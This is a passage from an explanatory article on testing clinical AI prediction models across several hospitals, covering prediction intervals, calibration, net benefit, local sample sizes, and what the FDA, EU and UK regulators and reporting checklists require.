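| Hospitals in the test | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval, plain scale | Prediction interval, logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66–0.94 | 0.04–1.56 | 0.03–1.00 |
| 4 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.55–1.05 | 0.46–0.95 |
| 8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.67–0.93 | 0.64–0.90 |
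| 20 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.69–0.91 | 0.67–0.89 |

Testing a model at three hospitals can show that it fails, but three are too few to usefully predict its performance at a fourth. Going from eight hospitals to 20 narrows the prediction interval only a little, because most of the remaining width comes from real variation between hospitals. To reduce that variation, a developer has to improve the model or the way clinics calibrate it.

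Even these intervals rely on a good estimate of τ, which a few hospitals can't provide. If eight hospitals had AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.05 and there were no testing error, the true τ could still be anywhere from 0.033 to 0.10. The estimate can also be exactly zero if the observed spread happens to be no larger than testing error would produce. The prediction interval then shrinks almost to the confidence interval, and the model looks reliable because the test was too small to detect the variation. An auditor can guard against this by recalculating the interval with larger values of τ, such as those found for similar models, and by publishing each hospital's result.

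The highest standard deviation among the held-out sites in the alcohol study by Hahn and colleagues was 0.19. At that value, the interval would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Probabilities and cut-offs

A model can rank patients correctly at a new hospital and still give them the wrong probabilities. Calibration means that the probabilities match what happens: of the people to whom the model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to be ill. An auditor can check this by fitting a line to the local results:

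actual log-odds of illness = *a* + *b* × log-odds according to the model

For a perfectly calibrated model, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If *b* is 1 but *a* is negative, the model overestimates everyone's risk, as happens when the illness is rarer than in the training data. If *b* is below 1, its probabilities are too extreme. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, for example, 75% of people with a predicted risk of 90% are ill, as are 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%. Neither fault changes the AUC. Both are easy to correct with enough local data, although the clinic should check the correction on other patients. If *b* is close to 0, the model's output is almost unrelated to who is ill at this hospital, and recalibration can't help.

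The clinic also has to decide whether the model is useful at the chosen cut-off, which depends on how many false alarms its doctors would accept to find one more case. Decision curve analysis, one of the evaluation methods that the FDA lists, puts this into a formula:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of people tested and *p* is the lowest risk at which doctors would act. If they would investigate anyone with a risk of at least 10%, they value one detected case as much as nine avoided false alarms, so the last factor is 1/9.

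In the earlier example of a clinic where 50 of 1,000 people are ill, the model detects 40 of them and raises 190 false alarms. At *p* = 10%, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.190/9 = 0.019, which is better than investigating nobody (0) or everybody (−0.056). If the follow-up test is risky and doctors would accept only four false alarms per detected case, *p* is 20% and the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.190/4 = −0.0075. The clinic would then do better without the model, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

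### How many local patients a test needs

The number of ill people usually limits a local test. To estimate a sensitivity *S* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, a clinic needs about

number of ill people = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*) / *d*²

| Aim of the local test | Ill people needed | People to test if half are ill | People to test if 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points | 62 | 124 | 1,240 |
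| Estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points | 246 | 492 | 4,920 |
| Show that sensitivity is above 70%, if it is really 80% | 153 | 306 | 3,060 |

The last row is the most relevant to an audit, because the FDA recommends comparing a confidence limit with a performance goal set in advance and does not generally accept a point estimate alone. If a model's true sensitivity is 80%, an audit with 62 ill people would fail about half the time to show that it exceeds 70%, while an audit with 153 would succeed four times out of five.

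A test of 1,240 people with 62 cases would also estimate an AUC of 0.80 to within about 0.07, and the ratio of actual to predicted cases to within about 25%. That is enough to detect a model that predicts twice as many cases as there are, but not to check its probabilities in detail.

A clinic that sees few cases can add known cases from its archive. This makes sensitivity easier to estimate, but archived cases may be more severe than new ones, and the combined sample no longer reflects how common the illness is, so it can't be used to check calibration. A small pilot can still expose a serious failure. If a model detects only four of the first ten ill people, its true sensitivity is very unlikely to be 80%, since a model with that sensitivity would detect four or fewer less than 1% of the time.

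Testing should continue after a model passes its first test. The FDA suggests that makers monitor their devices after release for changes in patients, disease prevalence and input data. A scanner upgrade can change the input suddenly, so a clinic should repeat at least a small silent test after each upgrade.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the FDA's draft comes closest to the audit described above. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse American hospitals or health systems may be appropriate for validating a device. Three sites are too few to predict performance at the next hospital, as the table of prediction intervals shows. The draft also recommends reporting results by site, but the groups need to be large enough for a statistical test only if the maker makes a specific performance claim about them.

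Where feasible, makers should also measure the same patient repeatedly with different operators and devices and compare the model's outputs, just as travelling-subject studies compare scans of the same person from different sites.

In the draft's sections on data management and validation, the FDA recommends processing test data only in ways that match the device's real use. That would rule out a score obtained by running ComBat once on all the hospitals in a study, although these sections do not mention ComBat or any other statistical harmonisation between sites.

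The draft is not yet final, but it has moved up the FDA's priorities. An earlier FDA list placed it on the B-list, which is for documents the agency publishes if resources permit.

Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI for coronary arteries, concludes that clearance therefore does not certify that a device has clinical benefit or that two current devices give comparable measurements.

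The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence. Clinical investigations must take place in a setting representative of normal use, but the regulation sets no minimum number of hospitals. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds rules for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative and reflect the geographical and practical setting in which the system will operate. Makers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

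These high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards that should spell out the requirements are late. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. (EU documents call them "harmonised standards", which has nothing to do with harmonising scans.)

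The agreement of May 2026 kept medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk rules, although the industry association MedTech Europe had wanted the requirements handled through medical-device law alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). In September, the German association of technical inspection bodies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of medical-device law could still remove devices from those rules.

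The British regulator, the MHRA, doesn't require a fixed number of test hospitals either. In 2021 it published ten principles of good machine learning practice with the FDA and Health Canada. One principle is that training and test data should be independent, and site is listed as a possible source of dependence. This is an argument against relying on a mixed-site split. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

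### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for articles about clinical prediction models. Authors should state how many centres took part and where they were, describe how they prepared the data, and report whether and how they measured differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals. The item on data preparation would cover ComBat, although it doesn't mention it by name. An article can satisfy the checklist and still report a weak test, because the checklist covers what authors disclose and doesn't require them to test at several hospitals.

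PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge studies of diagnostic AI models. It has separate questions for a model's development and its evaluation, grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Readers use it to assess both the risk of bias and whether the results apply to their own setting. A careful mixed-site test could have a low risk of bias and still produce results that don't apply to a new clinic.

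Such standards are voluntary, and researchers follow them only partly. In the coronary review, average compliance with CLAIM, a similar checklist for AI in medical imaging, was 63%.

### How many devices have multi-site evidence

The FDA publishes a decision summary for most of the devices it authorises. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 1,227 of these summaries, for AI devices authorised between 1995 and July 2025. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. The share with prospective testing, in which researchers collect new data for the test, stayed at about 10%. In a check of 78 devices, the language model and human readers agreed 90% of the time on whether testing had taken place at more than one site.

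*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* analysed 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found a lower figure. Test site locations were reported for only 127 devices (18%). Those 127 had a median of four sites, and at least three-quarters had two or more, so between 14% and 18% of all the devices had a documented test at several sites. The two studies' figures probably differ because of both their dates and their definitions, since a summary can mention several sites without identifying them.

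Both studies measure what makers disclosed, and some makers may have run tests they did not describe. Neither figure shows whether the test sites were left out of training, which matters more than how many there were. Devices that report their sites had a median of four, so a typical one would also have a very wide prediction interval. For most of the 691 devices, a hospital could not complete even the first step of the audit from public documents, because it could not find out which sites supplied the test patients.
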